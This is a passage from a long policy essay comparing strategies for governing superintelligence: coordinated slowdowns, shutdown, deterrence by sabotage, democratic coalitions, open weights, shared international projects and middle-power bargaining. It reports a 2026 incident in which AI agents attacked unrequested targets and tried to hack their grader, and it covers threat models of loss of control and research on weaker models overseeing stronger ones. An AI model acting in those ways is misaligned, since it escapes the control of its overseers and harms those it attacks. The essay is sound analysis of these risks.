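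Tom Davidson objects in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that the threat is too fragile. Presidents change, public support may fade, and a country that deliberates for a few days may act too late. It would also have to destroy the chip factories and the new robot-run industry along with the data centres, because billions of robots could quickly rebuild everything. Carrying out the threat would therefore mean destroying more every year, which makes the threat harder to believe.

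Kokotajlo replies that destroying data centres should be costly, so that nobody does it over a tariff. A state would still do it if it expected to lose all its power otherwise. But he admits there is a case in between, in which alignment research has made real progress and American companies say they can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments have doubts, but not enough to wreck the world economy, so the United States goes ahead and everyone hopes for the best. He still thinks this is better than today's race, because outsiders would have had years to examine the companies' arguments. However, it means that the threat deters only projects that governments can recognise as dangerous.

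Davidson would limit computing power and let software improve. If that deal failed, countries would have to spend years building data centres before they could race at full speed. Kokotajlo calls this very reasonable and would be happy with it. He prefers his own version partly because nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and he suspects that new kinds of AI are riskier than more of the same kind. Plentiful computing power would also let developers use safer but less efficient designs, such as models that reason in text people can read, since a tenfold loss of efficiency matters less if the supply of chips grows tenfold in a year or two.

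Davidson's version does less harm if the deal collapses suddenly, while Kokotajlo's gives safety researchers more to work with if the deal lasts, so the better choice depends on which outcome is more likely.

### Two other lists

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, described four scenarios in its May 2025 paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. MIRI finds only one acceptable, in which countries build the means to switch off dangerous AI development and then agree to halt it. In the others, the US government races to superintelligence through a national project, governments regulate AI companies only lightly, or countries threaten sabotage to hold back one another's AI development.

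The main objection to a halt, as to Plan S, is that it may not last. The list is also of limited use to an actor who can't get a halt, because calling the other three scenarios unacceptable doesn't help the example government decide which to avoid most.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, centres on the threat of sabotage. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and models it on nuclear deterrence. A state that tries to gain dominance through AI should expect its rivals to disable the project with cyberattacks or, if those fail, attacks on its data centres. This needs much less goodwill than Plan A because each state only has to protect itself.

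Deterrence works, however, only if states can see how far a rival has got and know what would provoke an attack. A training run is easier to mistake for something else than a missile launch is, so a state might strike too late, or hit a harmless project and start a war.

thezvi describes the destroyable data centres in AI 2040 as a version of the same idea. Open research would let rivals see what is happening, and an attack in Mongolia would be less likely to start a world war than missiles landing in northern Virginia. But both improvements depend on an agreement, which deterrence was supposed to make unnecessary.

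### Which plan to work on

The overall risk of takeover is the chance that the world ends up in each plan, multiplied by the risk under that plan and added up. People can lower it by making a safer plan more likely or by making a likely plan safer. The gains from one percentage point of each, using Greenblatt's Plans A and D, are:

Moving one point of probability from D to A: 0.01 × (risk under D − risk under A)

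Cutting the risk within D by one point: 0.01 × chance of D

Greenblatt puts the risk under Plan A at 7%. If Plan D has a 50% risk and a 40% chance of happening (both figures are invented), shifting one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A lowers the overall risk by 0.43 points, and cutting the risk under Plan D by one point lowers it by 0.40. The two gains are almost equal, so the choice depends on which is easier to achieve.

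Greenblatt concludes from his own figures that most effort should go into Plans C and D, and he stresses the role of AI companies' staff and leaders. In the invented example, if a good safety team cut the risk within D from 50% to 40%, the overall risk would fall by 4 points. Campaigners would have to move more than nine points of probability from D to A to achieve the same reduction. Few campaigns could do that for an agreement that has only a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

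The comparison changes with the figures. These are also invented, apart from the 7% for Plan A:

| Chance of D | Risk under D | Gain from moving one point to A | Gain from cutting the risk in D by one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 60% | 30% | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| 30% | 90% | 0.83 | 0.30 |

People who think a race would probably go fairly well should try to make it safer, and people who think it would almost certainly end in disaster should try to avoid it.

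A commenter on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* holds an extreme form of the second view. The commenter sees a 98% chance that humans will go extinct, or at least lose any real control of the future, if the leading companies go on roughly as they have. The commenter would therefore put most effort into preparing for unlikely futures in which people get lucky, for instance because the political will to stop AI suddenly appears. Card players call this playing to your outs, which means playing as if the next card will be one of the few that can still win you the hand.

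This follows from the same rule, because if nobody can lower the risk in the likely worlds, work there achieves nothing, however likely those worlds are. The conclusion holds only if those worlds really are hopeless. Someone who wrongly thinks they are will neglect the places where effort would have done the most good. Planners can also easily assume one lucky break, then another, and end up preparing for a world that will never exist. In the same discussion, the commenter says that more time would allow for some miracle, and guesses that it might be rescue by space aliens.

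Nate Soares of MIRI has a more practical reason to support Plan A, though he doubts it would work as written. In a comment that thezvi quotes, he calls AI 2040 the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but he expects people who work on alignment with the help of AI to converge on wrong answers. The attempt might still produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S, which he thinks has a chance. On this view, much of Plan A's value comes from the options it leaves open. Soares says humanity would have to be especially competent and especially lucky to make that switch, because people would be tempted to push on.

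Greenblatt has also advocated for Plan A since his 2025 post. He still thinks it is unlikely to happen, but considers it worthwhile to push for something like it, because partial or badly executed versions would help too. A campaign that falls short of Plan A may still lead a government to demand a year of testing, or make a company's leaders feel obliged to listen to their safety team. The comparison above would therefore undervalue the campaign if it counted only the probability of reaching Plan A. Safety research for Plan D has a similar advantage, since most of it would still be useful under Plans A, B or C.

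Different actors get different answers from the rule, even when they agree on every figure. A safety researcher at a leading company may be able to lower the risk under Plan D but can do little about a treaty. The example government has no leading company whose safety team it could strengthen, so the best it can do for Plan C or D may be to fund research that any company can use. It has more to offer Plan A, where it could train inspectors, test verification equipment or host data centres.

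### Objections to Plan A

Marius Hobbhahn's first reaction to Plan A was that "too many low probability things have to go right". A plan that needs five things to go right, each with a 60% chance if the earlier ones do, has about an 8% chance of working. Hobbhahn then decided that the plan had seemed unrealistic to him because the problem is hard, and that it was the best plan available. Tyler John had the same first reaction and still wants plans that can adapt more easily.

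Greenblatt's claim about partial versions is the best reply to multiplying the chances of each part, because that calculation assumes the plan is worthless unless every part succeeds. He thinks verification and strong transparency would achieve much of the plan's benefit without the rest. The few role-playing games are consistent with this, since the version in which players limited computing power without transparency was the one that failed roughly twice. As with other partial measures, the plan's value depends on which part is missing.

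The plan depends on China's agreement, among other things. Some critics thezvi quotes think China might accept equality with the United States in AI, but never a deal that locks in American superiority. In Kokotajlo's version the United States keeps its lead in computing power throughout, so this objection could be fatal to the plan. thezvi fears that no terms might be acceptable to both sides, but points out that many agreements looked impossible until they were signed. Scott Alexander, who worked on the plan, says in *Introducing Plan A* that the story assumes a wise American president but that China has to behave realistically. The group thinks China might agree because it has similar worries about the speed of change, social disruption and extinction.

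Other critics accept that inspectors could see what is happening but doubt that anyone would act on it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan is only half a deal because it details how to make computing visible to governments but includes no procedures for making decisions.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagines how this could fail. An Indian company publishes a training method that supposedly only makes its chatbot smoother to use. Academics suspect the model has also become more capable, but standard tests don't show it. The American regulator has 200 staff and is busy with complaints about biased models and a data centre that harms fish. By the time it has spoken to its Indian counterpart, companies elsewhere have copied the method, and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over it. A month later, tests suggest that models may be getting more inclined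 to scheme. The commenter guesses that regulation like this could slow progress by at most a factor of two.

Kokotajlo agrees that regulators may approve something dangerous, and calls it his group's number one concern. He responds that publication would let rival companies, foreign governments and academics examine the same evidence, and that rivals have a reason to point out dangers. He compares this to a court where both sides have lawyers. He adds that people who are very afraid of such mistakes should prefer Plan S.

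That is a fair answer to the problem of finding the danger, but the regulators in the commenter's story found it and then acted too slowly. A deal could address this by making certain findings stop a project automatically until both governments agree that it can continue. This would also stop some harmless projects.

Plan A is hard to justify if superintelligence isn't coming soon. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, says he would oppose the plan if he were sure that AI was a normal technology, and would be close to supporting it if he were sure that superintelligence would arrive by 2030. He isn't sure of either, so he favours work that helps in both cases, such as secure hardware and defences against pandemics. thezvi thinks this work is good but far from enough if superintelligence arrives.

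### Whether a shutdown would last

Kokotajlo prefers Plan A to Plan S mainly because a shutdown would eventually break down, and the race would then resume at full speed. He also worries about hidden projects. Under Plan A, governments can adjust the speed of the open projects to stay ahead of a hidden one, while under a shutdown even a slow hidden project would eventually lead. And a shutdown would give up the benefits of AI at the level of human experts, which he thinks people could probably control.

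The commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement who imagined the Indian chatbot argues that governments willing to accept Plan A could also dismantle the supply of chips by destroying the factories, the machines that print the most advanced chips and the equipment for making those machines, and by dispersing the engineers. Factories are much easier to find and count than ideas. If the agreement then collapsed, the commenter expects rebuilding to take 10 to 20 years, leaving time to negotiate a new one.

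In that exchange, the AI Futures Project accepts that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but objects that a hidden project with 100,000 chips, fairly unimportant in a world full of data centres, could be decisive in a world without them. The commenter answers that spies would probably find the project and that its chips would wear out after about five years. Even a very capable AI would also find it harder to seize power in a world without robot factories or large data centres to take over.

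The dispute is partly about how the world would use the time. The commenter hopes that in a century the great powers could be as friendly as France and Germany are today, and would then handle AI better. The AI Futures Project points out that a pause without stronger AI systems gives researchers less to study. People who expect politics to improve more than alignment research have good reason to prefer a shutdown, if they also think it can last.

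### Plans that change when an assumption fails

All these plans rest on assumptions that may turn out to be false, so a planner needs to decide beforehand what to do if they are. Kokotajlo has said he would lean towards Plan S if he became convinced that agreements could hold for decades. He would want something faster if a ten-year slowdown would mean simply trusting the Chinese Communist Party not to take over the world. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes similar advice for a responsible company under Plan C and notes which decisions should change if events don't go as expected.

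The example government could write its own version:

- It assumes that the United States and China will let each other verify a deal. If either refuses a serious offer, staff should move from treaty work to American domestic rules, which Congress could pass without China's consent.
- It assumes that dangerous AI needs large data centres. If someone trains a frontier model without one, inspections will miss too much. The government should then stop relying on them and put more effort into limits on the chip supply, as long as the new method still needs many advanced chips.
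- It assumes that AI systems can help solve alignment. If the evidence from a slowdown suggests that they can't, the government should argue for a full halt, as Soares hopes world leaders would.
- It assumes that Washington will do something. If the next American administration chooses to race, the government should pay for safety research that companies can use quickly and turn to its own access to AI.

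Buterin proposes that people who disagree about AI publicly agree in advance on which events would count as serious, such as unemployment above 25% or a new kind of pandemic. If enough of these events happened by a certain date, sceptics would become much more open to a slowdown. Both sides could accept the bargain because each expects to be right.

thezvi likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour it, because people have already rushed past many of the warning signs they once considered obvious. A government can do something about this at home by attaching money or legal powers to the trigger. Parliament could, for example, approve the budget for more inspectors now and release it automatically when the event occurs, so that ministers would have to act to stop it.

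## Whether it matters who controls access to superintelligence

If Washington chooses to race, the example government will move staff from treaty work to its own access to AI. That is worth its diplomats' time only if four premises hold:

1. Someone will be able to control superintelligence.
2. Some possible controllers would bring about much better outcomes than others.
3. This government can change who the controller is.
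4. Its efforts won't make superintelligence arrive sooner, or less safely, by enough to cancel the gain.

The first three multiply together, and the fourth is a cost to subtract. If loss of control scores 0, then roughly:

Gain = chance that someone has control × shift towards a better controller × how much better that controller is

Cost = added chance that nobody has control × average value of the outcomes in which someone does

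Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 70% chance that someone can control superintelligence, that a good controller is worth 50 points more than a bad one, and that the government's work can make a good one 4 percentage points more likely. The gain from that work is 0.7 × 0.04 × 50 = 1.4 points. If outcomes under human control are on average 40 points better than losing control, the work stops being worthwhile once it adds 3.5 percentage points to the chance of losing control. For a person who puts the chance of control at only 5%, the gain is 0.1 points, and a quarter of a percentage point of extra risk cancels it.

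### Five things that "control" can cover

Different people can hold different powers over the same AI system:

- **Ownership:** who can sell the system, copy it or publish it.
- **Use:** who may run it, and for what.
- **Values:** who decides what it aims for and what it refuses to do.
- **The off switch:** who can stop it.
- **Income:** who gets the money it earns.

A foreign government that owned part of Anthropic would still have lost Mythos 5 in the June 2026 cut-off, like any other foreign customer. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentions reports from the same month that the company had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations. The agency reportedly had Anthropic's engineers helping it while allied ministries had no access to Mythos 5.

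A government should therefore work out which of the five it needs. Its hospitals need to be able to use the system. If it fears attack, it should care more about the system's values and the off switch. If it expects many of its workers to lose their jobs, it should care more about the income.

### Whether anyone could control superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI reject the first premise. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that nobody could control a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods. Developers adjust billions of numbers until an AI system scores well in training, rather than writing its aims directly, and many different aims could produce the same scores. Similarly, people evolved a taste for sugar because it led them to nourishing food, but they later invented sweeteners with no calories. A superintelligence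 with slightly wrong aims could outwit anyone who tried to correct it, and engineers might not survive to learn from the failure as they normally would.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, argues that people could lose control of a superintelligence even if it never rebelled. In *Control Inversion* (2025), he compares a person in charge of one to a chief executive whose staff work far faster than he does. At 50 times his speed, they would do a year of his work in about a week. The executive could approve their summaries but couldn't follow their work, and they would soon be making the real decisions.

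If these writers are right, the country that wins the race gains nothing, because the AI it builds takes over. The best available evidence is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei describes OpenAI's agents as a swarm that attacked targets nobody had asked it to attack, sacrificed some of its own members for the group and tried to hack the program grading it. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

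The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor interpret the break-in differently. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026), they argue that known methods of containing agents would have prevented it, and that OpenAI hadn't applied them. But they expect control to keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest enough in it.

The break-in is good evidence that a leading company can lose control of agents well short of superintelligence. It is much weaker evidence that control is impossible, because a more careful company might have avoided it. Pessimism about control is also not enough to show that it hardly matters who builds superintelligence. Suppose a careless developer has a 2% chance of keeping control and a careful one has a 6% chance. Disaster is very likely either way, but the careful developer triples the chance of avoiding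 it. Who builds it stops mattering only if every builder has about the same chance. Yudkowsky and Soares believe this, but someone who thinks disaster is very likely and that some builders have a better chance than others should still care who gets there first.

### Whether democracies should lead

Amodei thinks a careful developer can keep control, so he puts more weight on the second premise. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that a coalition of democracies should gain a clear lead in powerful AI by securing its supply of chips, "scaling quickly" and denying chips to adversaries. The coalition would use AI for military superiority and share the benefits with countries that supported it. Eventually, even its worst adversaries would be better off giving up the competition and accepting the same bargain.

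Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. He proposes a coalition whose members would share chips and chip-making machines, coordinate safety rules, defend one another and reject AI-powered repression. Each would keep full authority over its own affairs, and he hopes the whole world would eventually join. He doesn't propose giving members a vote on any company's models. Joining would give the example government access to advanced AI, but the strongest member could probably change the terms.

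One argument that it matters who controls superintelligence starts from the danger that AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse orders. Anthropic warns that this may remove a limit on authoritarian rule. Democracies would still have elections and courts to limit their leaders.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a comfortable lead would let democracies slow down when the work became dangerous. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes a much simpler argument from President Trump, that "whoever wins AI wins".

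Critics object to dividing the world into good and bad governments. An article in Current Affairs calls Amodei's view of international relations "shockingly simplistic" and expresses alarm that he would strengthen the American military under its present leadership. How a government treats its own citizens is also a poor guide to how it treats foreigners. A country choosing between possible controllers of superintelligence should ask which one is more likely to attack or coerce it, and that may not be the autocracy.

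Amodei concedes some of this in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he ranks the actors he fears might misuse AI to seize power. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, and democracies with advanced AI come second, ahead of other autocracies with large data centres and ahead of AI companies such as his own. He compares armed democracies to an immune system, which the body needs but which can attack it. His remedies include banning mass surveillance and propaganda at home and preventing a handful of people from operating a drone army alone. In his June essay he suggests giving courts or a legal review panel an "off switch" for autonomous weapons.

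These safeguards would make a leading democracy safer for its own citizens. They would do less for the example country, because Amodei wants to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons but accepts their use against foreign adversaries.

### A race that both sides could lose

Excluding China may also make China race harder. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that China Daily, a state newspaper, compared coordination among American companies to a club that drafts its rules before announcing the guest list. We would expect a state newspaper to dislike the plan. But Chinese standards officials also acknowledge that AI may go beyond human control, so the American and Chinese governments share at least one worry.

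Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, argues in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that the democratic coalition would make the race worse for everyone. He calls it a "suicide race" because both sides would lose as soon as either one finished, whereas an ordinary arms race leaves one side stronger. He expects that if the West scales quickly, China will almost certainly do the same and both will cut corners. He thinks they would reach AI that matches people at essentially every mental task before anyone knows how to control it.

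Whether a country should race depends on what it compares racing with. Suppose each of two rivals scores 100 if it wins and keeps control, 20 if the other wins and keeps control, 50 if nobody builds superintelligence, and 0 if nobody keeps control. They are equally likely to win. If c is the chance that the winner keeps control, racing is worth:

c × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20) = 60c

Holding back together is worth 50 to each country, so racing is better only if c is above 83%. But a country that holds back alone gets only 20c, because its rival is then certain to win. If c is the same either way, racing is better than holding back alone, however small c is. Holding back alone is better only if the pressure of a race would cut c by more than two-thirds, for instance from 80% to 25%.

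On these figures, Amodei and Tegmark could both be right, and their disagreement is about whether stopping together is possible. Tegmark has complained elsewhere that people who want to race safely usually assume that superintelligence is inevitable, which rules out stopping together.

Tegmark wants each country to allow what he calls tool AI, which people can control and which helps with specific goals such as finding drugs or driving cars. Developers of anything more general would first have to show with figures that it was safe. He points out that nuclear regulators already require a meltdown risk below 0.0001% a year. Countries would adopt such rules out of self-interest, as they did for medicines and aircraft, and the United States and China would later press everyone else to follow.

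This is attractive because no government has to begin by trusting another. But it requires each government to give up a possible military advantage until safety is proven, which Tegmark accepts could take decades. He says general AI would add little for now to what tools can do, but a military commander who expects superintelligence to win wars won't agree.

### Spreading AI so that no one controls it

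A third group finds no single controller acceptable, not even a democracy, and would give advanced AI to as many people as possible. The most direct way is to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so anyone with enough chips can run it. Meta's CEO, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in 2024 that the world is safer when AI is widespread, because large institutions can then use it to check smaller bad actors. Meta released open models at the time, so he had a commercial interest in the argument. Vitalik Buterin adds that societies should prioritize speeding up defensive technology, so that an attacker with the same AI gains less from it.

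Open weights have a clear advantage for the example government because nobody in Washington could have disabled a model that its hospitals were already running on their own computers. AI 2040 also aims to spread AI widely, but only alongside a slowdown.

How much power an open model gives its users depends on how far it trails the best closed models. In late September 2026 the strongest closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. Xiaomi reports that its open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3, ahead of Kimi K3 at 44. These scores don't directly show how many months open models are behind. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that they lagged by about three months on average, but that estimate is now a year old. The gap may not matter much for ordinary work, and Tom's Hardware reports that many users have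 switched to cheaper models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

A short lag could still be decisive if progress became extremely fast. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) considers a scenario in which AI methods become 100,000 times more efficient within a year. If that progress were steady, a developer three months behind would be using methods about 18 times less efficient than the leader's. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* says that the first project to reach superintelligence might share it by publishing the model, but that this would be the project's own choice. Openness therefore works against concentration of power only if the leader keeps publishing even after it has a reason to stop.

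The main objection to open models is misuse. Amodei says Anthropic's tests in mid-2025 suggested that AI models might already be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several areas relevant to making a biological weapon. The company runs a separate filter to block answers that could help someone make one, which accounts for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. Someone who downloads an open model can leave the filter out. Other barriers are weak too. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu.

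Amodei says the best objection to his worry is that few people may want to carry out a biological attack, since it would take months of patience and might well infect the attacker. He doesn't want to rely on this, because one person who did want to would be enough.

Attack and defence are more evenly matched in computing than in biology. A germ spreads by itself, while many people must act quickly to organise vaccines and air filters. Amodei has limited hopes for biological defence, but he thinks cyber defence could keep up with attackers if people invest in it. The case for sharing AI widely is therefore stronger for AI that finds software flaws than for AI that designs biological viruses, though hospitals with old computers would need time to install the fixes.

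Part of the problem would be avoided if many companies in many countries each ran their own filters. But each company would save money by dropping its filters, so governments would have to make them compulsory everywhere. The world would then need an institution to enforce the rule, and someone would have to control that institution.

### Sharing control through an institution

The philosopher William MacAskill, writing for Forethought, proposes an international AI project modeled on Intelsat, the international body that ran early communications satellites. Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more AI companies to eventually build superintelligence. MacAskill hopes this would let the project slow down at dangerous moments and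 keep any one country from controlling the result.

Shares would determine both profits and votes:

| Holder | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

Only countries could vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes, which the United States would hold on its own. Major decisions, such as which values to train into the AI and when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

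The vote shares would restrain the United States less than they appear to. If companies and individuals bought the whole 23%, those shares would carry no votes, and the American 52% would become 52 out of 77, or 67.5% of the votes, just over two-thirds. Only the requirement for the founders' agreement would still restrain the United States, and the draft treaty attached to the proposal leaves it out. Any country negotiating to join should insist on restoring that requirement.

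The physical safeguards are stronger. Forethought would put half the data centres outside the United States and give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches. If the technology allows it, each founding country would also hold an encrypted part of the finished model, and nobody could run the model unless six of those countries agreed. These measures are meant to guard against the United States trying to take over the project.

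A country outside the project could buy limited access to its models if it stopped training frontier AI. It would also receive part of the 10% of shares that the project would divide among countries, half equally and half by population. If about 190 countries qualified, a country of 50 million people would get roughly 0.06% of all shares. With a hypothetical annual profit of $1 trillion, that would be about $570 million, or $11 a person. The money would be welcome but wouldn't replace many lost wages.

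In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) describes a model that leaves development to companies and encourages people worldwide to own them. The model also includes stronger corporate governance, a government framework for safety, and protection against seizure of investors' property. *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* explains that individuals and foreign governments could invest, and that there could be one company or many, most likely in the United States. Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo" and doesn't claim great confidence in it.

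He would let the market distribute shares, so a country's stake would depend on what it could afford. At a company worth $1 trillion, the 0.06% that MacAskill would give the example country for free would cost about $600 million. How much influence that stake gave the country would depend on the company's rules, since many technology founders keep shares with extra votes. The country would still get access through ordinary contracts.

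Bostrom's model has the advantage of relying on property rights, which courts have enforced for centuries. But courts have never had to protect foreigners' shares in a company whose product could decide a war. MacAskill's plan deals with this danger directly, but it would need nine governments to agree on something none of them has tried. Because an international project could be bureaucratic and would concentrate a great deal of power, MacAskill is uncertain whether it would be better than well-regulated private companies.

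### Whether AI will spread like electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor think the debate about who controls superintelligence starts from a mistaken view of AI. *AI as Normal Technology*, which they wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, rejects the view of AI as something like a separate species. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect great changes. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says these changes will take decades, because so much has to go right before a more capable model changes the economy in a useful way.

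On this view, nobody will take control of superintelligence at a particular moment, just as nobody took control of electricity. People will have time to notice mistakes and write rules for each use. A government that signed a ten-year contract on bad terms because it feared being left behind would have done so needlessly.

The two responded to the events of 2026 in their September essay, which deals with the Hugging Face break-in. They want the law to make AI companies clearly liable for what their agents do. They also want more research on controlling agents, usable tools based on what researchers already know, and changes inside companies so that staff adopt those tools. They would use standards for how companies organise themselves as a main way to slow frontier AI development. Their response is serious and closer to Amodei's September proposals than the phrase "normal technology" suggests.

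Narayanan (2026) says in a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that their framework holds unless the trend breaks, for example because AI systems begin to improve themselves. Two months later, Amodei wrote that AI's growing ability to build its successors was already the main reason for faster progress. Amodei can see data that Narayanan can't, but he also has an interest in promoting his company.

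Narayanan replies that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He may well be right about jobs, because employers take years to reorganise, but an attacker doesn't have to wait for them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before any customer had adopted them, so slow economic change offers only limited protection against a sudden advantage in hacking or war.

### Who would hold each power

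The four plans for shaping access would distribute the five powers very differently.

| | Democratic coalition | Open weights | International project | Open investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Companies in member states | Anyone with a copy | The project | Shareholders worldwide |
| Use | Members, but not adversaries | Anyone with enough chips | Members, with limited access for others | Customers |
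| Values | Companies, within members' laws | Anyone who retrains a copy | Two-thirds vote | Companies, within government rules |
| Off switch | Companies and their governments | Each user, for their own copy | Founding members | Companies and their governments |
| Income | Companies, with benefits shared through trade | Whoever sells services | Shareholders, with 10% set aside | Shareholders worldwide |

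Amodei cares most about who controls use, because his coalition works by admitting some countries and excluding others. Supporters of open weights also care about use, but they want nobody to be able to take access away. MacAskill concentrates on values and the off switch, and Bostrom on ownership and income. Yudkowsky, Soares and Aguirre think none of these powers would matter once superintelligence existed, so the only useful off switch is one that stops people from building it. Narayanan and Kapoor would leave most of the powers in the table to ordinary law, but they want companies to be able to stop their agents and to be made to pay for the damage those agents do.

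### What an outsider can change

The third premise is true for some of these powers and false for others. The example government has almost no influence over whether an American or a Chinese company builds superintelligence first. If it considered only that race, it would give up on shaping access altogether. But it has more influence over the terms on which it uses AI, since it can negotiate a contract, buy chips, or download an open model today without anyone's permission.

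Anton Leicht told 80,000 Hours that by default most countries without frontier developers will get all the risks of AI and few of the benefits. But a country that needs better terms may not be able to get them. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany get founding seats in MacAskill's plan because the chip industry depends on them. A country that supplies nothing essential would probably be among those sharing the 10%.

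For a middle power, then, the second premise should compare dependable access with no access, or having a say over the off switch with having none. The 50-point figure in the opening example would need a new estimate, because the gap between being a well-treated customer and a badly treated one could be much smaller than that between freedom and tyranny.

### Whether trying brings superintelligence closer

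Most plans for shaping access could also make superintelligence arrive sooner, most obviously a democratic coalition that scales quickly. Open investment would give companies more money to spend on chips, and open weights let rivals learn from one another's work. Forethought proposes training runs 3 or 10 times larger than they would otherwise be, to put the project far ahead of its competitors. MacAskill admits that this would speed up AI, but says he would gladly accept that in return for developers who can stop and start.

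The trade may be a good one, because time for research is more useful late in development than early. Amodei compares pausing in 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, since the models of that period couldn't act or deceive in any coherent way. Today's models can do both, so researchers can study the problem directly. A project that brought superintelligence forward by a year, then stopped for six months just before reaching it, might learn more from the pause than it lost by speeding up. But the acceleration comes first, so if the founders fell out after paying for the data centres, the world would have the extra speed without the pause.

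Talk of an AI race can do damage before anyone builds anything. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that American companies have used the fear of China to win contracts and avoid regulation, and that this account may misrepresent what China is doing. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America describes the method as "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". An ally that justifies its AI plans by citing the danger of Chinese dominance makes it a little harder to win support for a joint slowdown.

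Amodei has changed his mind on part of this. In January 2026 he called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". By September he wanted developers to slow down. As a first step, companies would give independent evaluators nearly the same access as their own employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on limits, and democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. As Kumari notes, he still wants the democracies to keep their lead over China, so he will accept a slowdown without China only if it is no longer than that lead.

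### Findings that should change minds

Embedded evaluators could help show whether it matters who builds the AI. If they found that models from careful and careless companies disobeyed about equally often, and that both disobeyed more as they became more capable, a supporter of the democratic coalition should move towards Yudkowsky and Soares's view. If careful companies' models disobeyed far less often, and the gap lasted from one generation to the next, a pessimist should start to care who wins.

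It would also help to know whether a weaker system can supervise a stronger one, since people will be the weaker party. Tegmark and his colleagues have tested this by setting an overseer model called Guard against a more intelligent adversary called Houdini. If oversight kept working as the gap in intelligence widened, there would be more reason to think about who should be in charge. If it failed at a small gap, prevention would look better than any of the plans in the table.

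Someone who wants to spread AI widely should become more favourable to control by an institution if an open model contributed to a serious biological attack, because spreading AI would then be too dangerous. They should do the same if open models fell years behind, because spreading them would no longer give anyone much power. Fast vaccines, clean indoor air and reliable screening of DNA orders would be reasons to favour wide access more.

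The choice between a democratic coalition and a shared institution depends on how the strongest democracy behaves. Another order like the one in June 2026, if it were aimed at allies and lasted a year, would make MacAskill's kill switches look much more valuable than a promise of shared chips. An American law guaranteeing allies' access would make MacAskill's nine-country project less necessary if the courts enforced it against a president.

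Narayanan has said that the clearest evidence against his view would be several years' worth of progress in AI methods within a single year, with AI systems doing most of the research and people outside the companies confirming it. If companies report that AI does most of their research but progress outside the laboratory stays steady through 2028, the example government should sign short contracts and worry less about who comes first.

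## How a state without leading AI companies can bargain for access

Even a short contract needs a willing supplier, and frontier AI companies can do without any one middle power's business. The example government therefore has to give the United States a reason to keep supplying it, and that reason must still hold after American companies have built far more powerful AI.

Tom Davidson's 2026 plan for middle powers, written for Forethought, advises them to help the United States build superintelligence before China does, and to secure a reward for helping. He has in mind democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. He expects American companies to build superintelligence in American data centres and under American law, which could leave the United States producing something like 99% of the world's output. But he also thinks it is unclear whether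 the United States or China will get there first, so for now the United States needs its allies.

The plan has two stages, though success at either would be enough. Middle powers first keep as much economic and military leverage as they can. They then use it to ensure that superintelligence, once it exists, refuses to help a superpower crush them.

### Making a cut-off expensive

Davidson wants middle powers to insist on the same commercial terms as American companies, and on comparable access for their armed forces. AI companies would gain from this, because more customers means higher prices. The US government may still object, so he lists ways to make a cut-off costly:

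- **Host data centres in return for access.** Computers abroad also strengthen an AI company's position in disputes with its own government.
- **Use a lot of AI.** The more a country buys, the more revenue a company loses by cutting it off.
- **Buy shares.** Once the leading companies are listed on the stock market, states could invest billions or even trillions in exchange for promises of access.
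- **Support American foreign policy.** Washington then has a reason to keep its allies strong.
- **Keep China as an alternative.** If America withholds its best AI and China offers its own, middle powers should be ready to sell their chips and chip-making machines to China instead.
- **Demand kill switches.** If the United States withdrew access, its allies could destroy American data centres. Davidson takes this idea from the AI Futures Project.

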